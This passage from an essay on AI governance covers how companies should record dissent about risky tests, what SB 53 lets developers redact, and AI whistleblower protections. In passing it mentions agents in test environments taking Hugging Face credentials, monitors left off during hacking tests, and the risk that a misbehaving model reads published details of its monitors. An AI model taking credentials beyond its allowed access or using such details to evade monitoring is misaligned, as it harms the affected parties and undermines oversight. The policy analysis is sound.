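A reader with no technical training could learn from the public page that the officer who set aside a doubt about the test had a bonus at stake. The bonus does not make the decision wrong, but a legislator or investor would know whom to question and what to ask. The page names no junior employees and includes nothing that would help a thief find the model.

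The statement on the public page that "Staff paused the test each time" is accurate, but it leaves out a fault noted in the confidential record, which is that one pause came six minutes late. An assessor who had read both records should ask the company to add that fact, and should say so publicly if it refused. If the assessor saw only the public page or a summary written by managers, the omission would probably remain.

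The two records would also need to match evidence that the decision-makers did not produce. The assessor could compare the approval times with the computer logs, ask the dissenting adviser whether the entry was fair, and check the night rota. An ordinary auditor could do most of this in a few days.

### What a company may withhold

Under SB 53, a developer may remove information from a document it has to publish only if this is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It may not remove information just because it is embarrassing. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose, and keep the original for five years.

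These grounds justify withholding some governance information but not most of it. A list of everyone who can copy the model's weights would help a spy choose whom to bribe. Delaney and colleagues therefore want information about defences against malicious insiders to go to regulators in a separate confidential annex. They also warn that a misbehaving model might read what its developer publishes. That risk is a reason to conceal how a monitor works, but hardly a reason to conceal whether it was on or how often executives overruled the risk staff.

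The redaction rule has two weaknesses. It applies only to documents the developer has to publish, so if nobody wrote down an objection, there is no original to keep. Also, under AGORA's text of the law, California's attorney general can sue over a missing or misleading document, but nobody is appointed to read what a company has removed, so the attorney general would first need a reason to suspect something.

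The manager whose decision is at issue should not make the final decision on a redaction. Under a better procedure, the company's security staff would propose the cut, an outside assessor would read the missing passage and publish whether the stated reason holds, and the regulator would settle any dispute. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence from its November study, but could not restore it. Regulators might eventually do this work on site. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a draft federal bill called the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

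Publishing later is often better than never publishing. Details of a software flaw, for example, are usually much less dangerous once someone has fixed it. Charnock and colleagues suggest a similar delay for commercially sensitive facts, such as whether an internal model belongs to the same family as a public one, with regulators and auditors told first. Each redaction should have an expiry date, after which the company publishes the passage unless it gives a fresh reason not to. Otherwise a passage withheld temporarily can stay secret because nobody remembers to review it.

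A delay in telling the public about an incident should never delay telling its victims. Long before anyone else needed a full account, Hugging Face needed to know which of its credentials the agents had taken.

### Whistleblowers

Redaction rules don't help if a company hides a record or never made one. An employee may then be the only person who can correct the official account. In the wiki case, employees told journalists about pressure to keep quiet.

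Speaking up can cost AI researchers money. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, risked nearly $2 million in equity when he left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes or other violations, and the risks that worried the signatories were not yet illegal.

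SB 53 gives some employees substantial protection. A large developer must provide an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to the person who reported a concern, and share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter, withholding each report from any director accused in it. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, welcomes the secure channel and the duty to post notices of workers' rights, but thinks the law falls short overall.

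The main weakness of California's AI law is that its whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The protections would cover a member of the safety team but might not cover an engineer who happened to notice that a test machine was online. She could still report a violation under California's general whistleblower law.

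The special protections also apply only to reports made to the attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors, and colleagues with power to investigate, not to journalists or outside assessors. The exclusion of assessors matters more now that METR and others work inside companies, because an employee who tells an assessor that the official record is false may be taking a greater risk than one who calls a federal agency. A developer that wants its assessors to hear the truth should promise in writing not to punish anyone for talking to them.

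Sayidali and colleagues criticise the law for protecting safety warnings only if the danger is catastrophic, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Few of the incidents of 2026 came anywhere near that. But the law also protects covered employees who report violations of its other rules, which include a requirement that large developers follow their own published frameworks. If a developer promised in its framework to run monitors during hacking tests, a safety engineer could report that they were off without having to predict a catastrophe. Precise promises therefore help whistleblowers as well as regulators, because employees have very little to report if a framework mostly lists what the company "may" do.

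The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect people who warn of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. Federal law has used that standard for government employees for decades. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill with nearly identical rules that would also cover contractors. Covering contractors matters because Anthropic's incidents all happened in test environments supplied by another company, and someone there might well have been the first to notice a bad connection.

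Whistleblowers can help check the record of dissent, but they can't replace it, because they have to notice the problem, understand its importance and be willing to risk their careers. With an accurate record, objections would reach the board without a leak, which would spare some of them that risk.

### The objection that records become defensive paperwork

People choose their words more carefully when they expect outsiders to read them. A research lead may ask a lawyer to check her proposal. An adviser with doubts may raise them by phone, so that nobody can later ask why the company ignored them. The company would then have more documents but worse ones, and its managers would lose frank advice. Charnock and colleagues share part of this worry. They warn that pressure to disclose could discourage a company from examining itself too closely, and that frequent reporting could lead to rushed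 or improper reports. They also fear that companies will treat a recommended list as all they need to do.

Some published minutes of biosafety committees record a vote but no reasons, which shows that the problem is real. On the other hand, Charnock and colleagues cite 2005 research by Vinten and colleagues which found that employees tend to do their jobs better when they expect an audit. However, a nervous employee might do better work and still not write honest records.

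A company can reduce the harm by asking for less writing. A record should use material that already exists, such as the approval message, the alert and the computer log, rather than an essay written afterwards. Ordinary projects do not need a record. If a laboratory has 50 dangerous projects a year and spends three hours documenting each decision, the total is 150 hours. Delaney and colleagues would also let developers reuse recent tests and write short reports when risk has barely changed. Developers will need much of this material anyway, because auditors cannot test a control that has left no record. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that six developers promised the White House "robust internal controls" and independent audits in September 2026.

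The dates on a record are often the quickest way to tell whether it is real. Criteria should be recorded before the results, and objections before the accidents that proved them right. If every entry dates from the week before an audit, the record was probably made for show.

The wording is another clue. Somebody can check "two people watched the monitor each night" against the rota, but "we took appropriate precautions" could describe almost any test. A risk report should also contain counterarguments, and if the company raises only objections it can dismiss in a sentence, it has probably avoided the difficult ones.

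A real record also contains some bad news and signs that somebody acted on it. Over a year of hazardous work, an assessor would expect a few refusals, a late repair, an exception somebody regretted, and a test that went ahead only after the committee had changed it. Managers who know this can invent a harmless objection or two, so the assessor should choose some decisions at random and talk privately to the people involved. If a company has approved 200 dangerous tests in a row without a single refusal or condition, its researchers may be unusually careful, but the assessor should still ask to see any proposals they withdrew before a vote.
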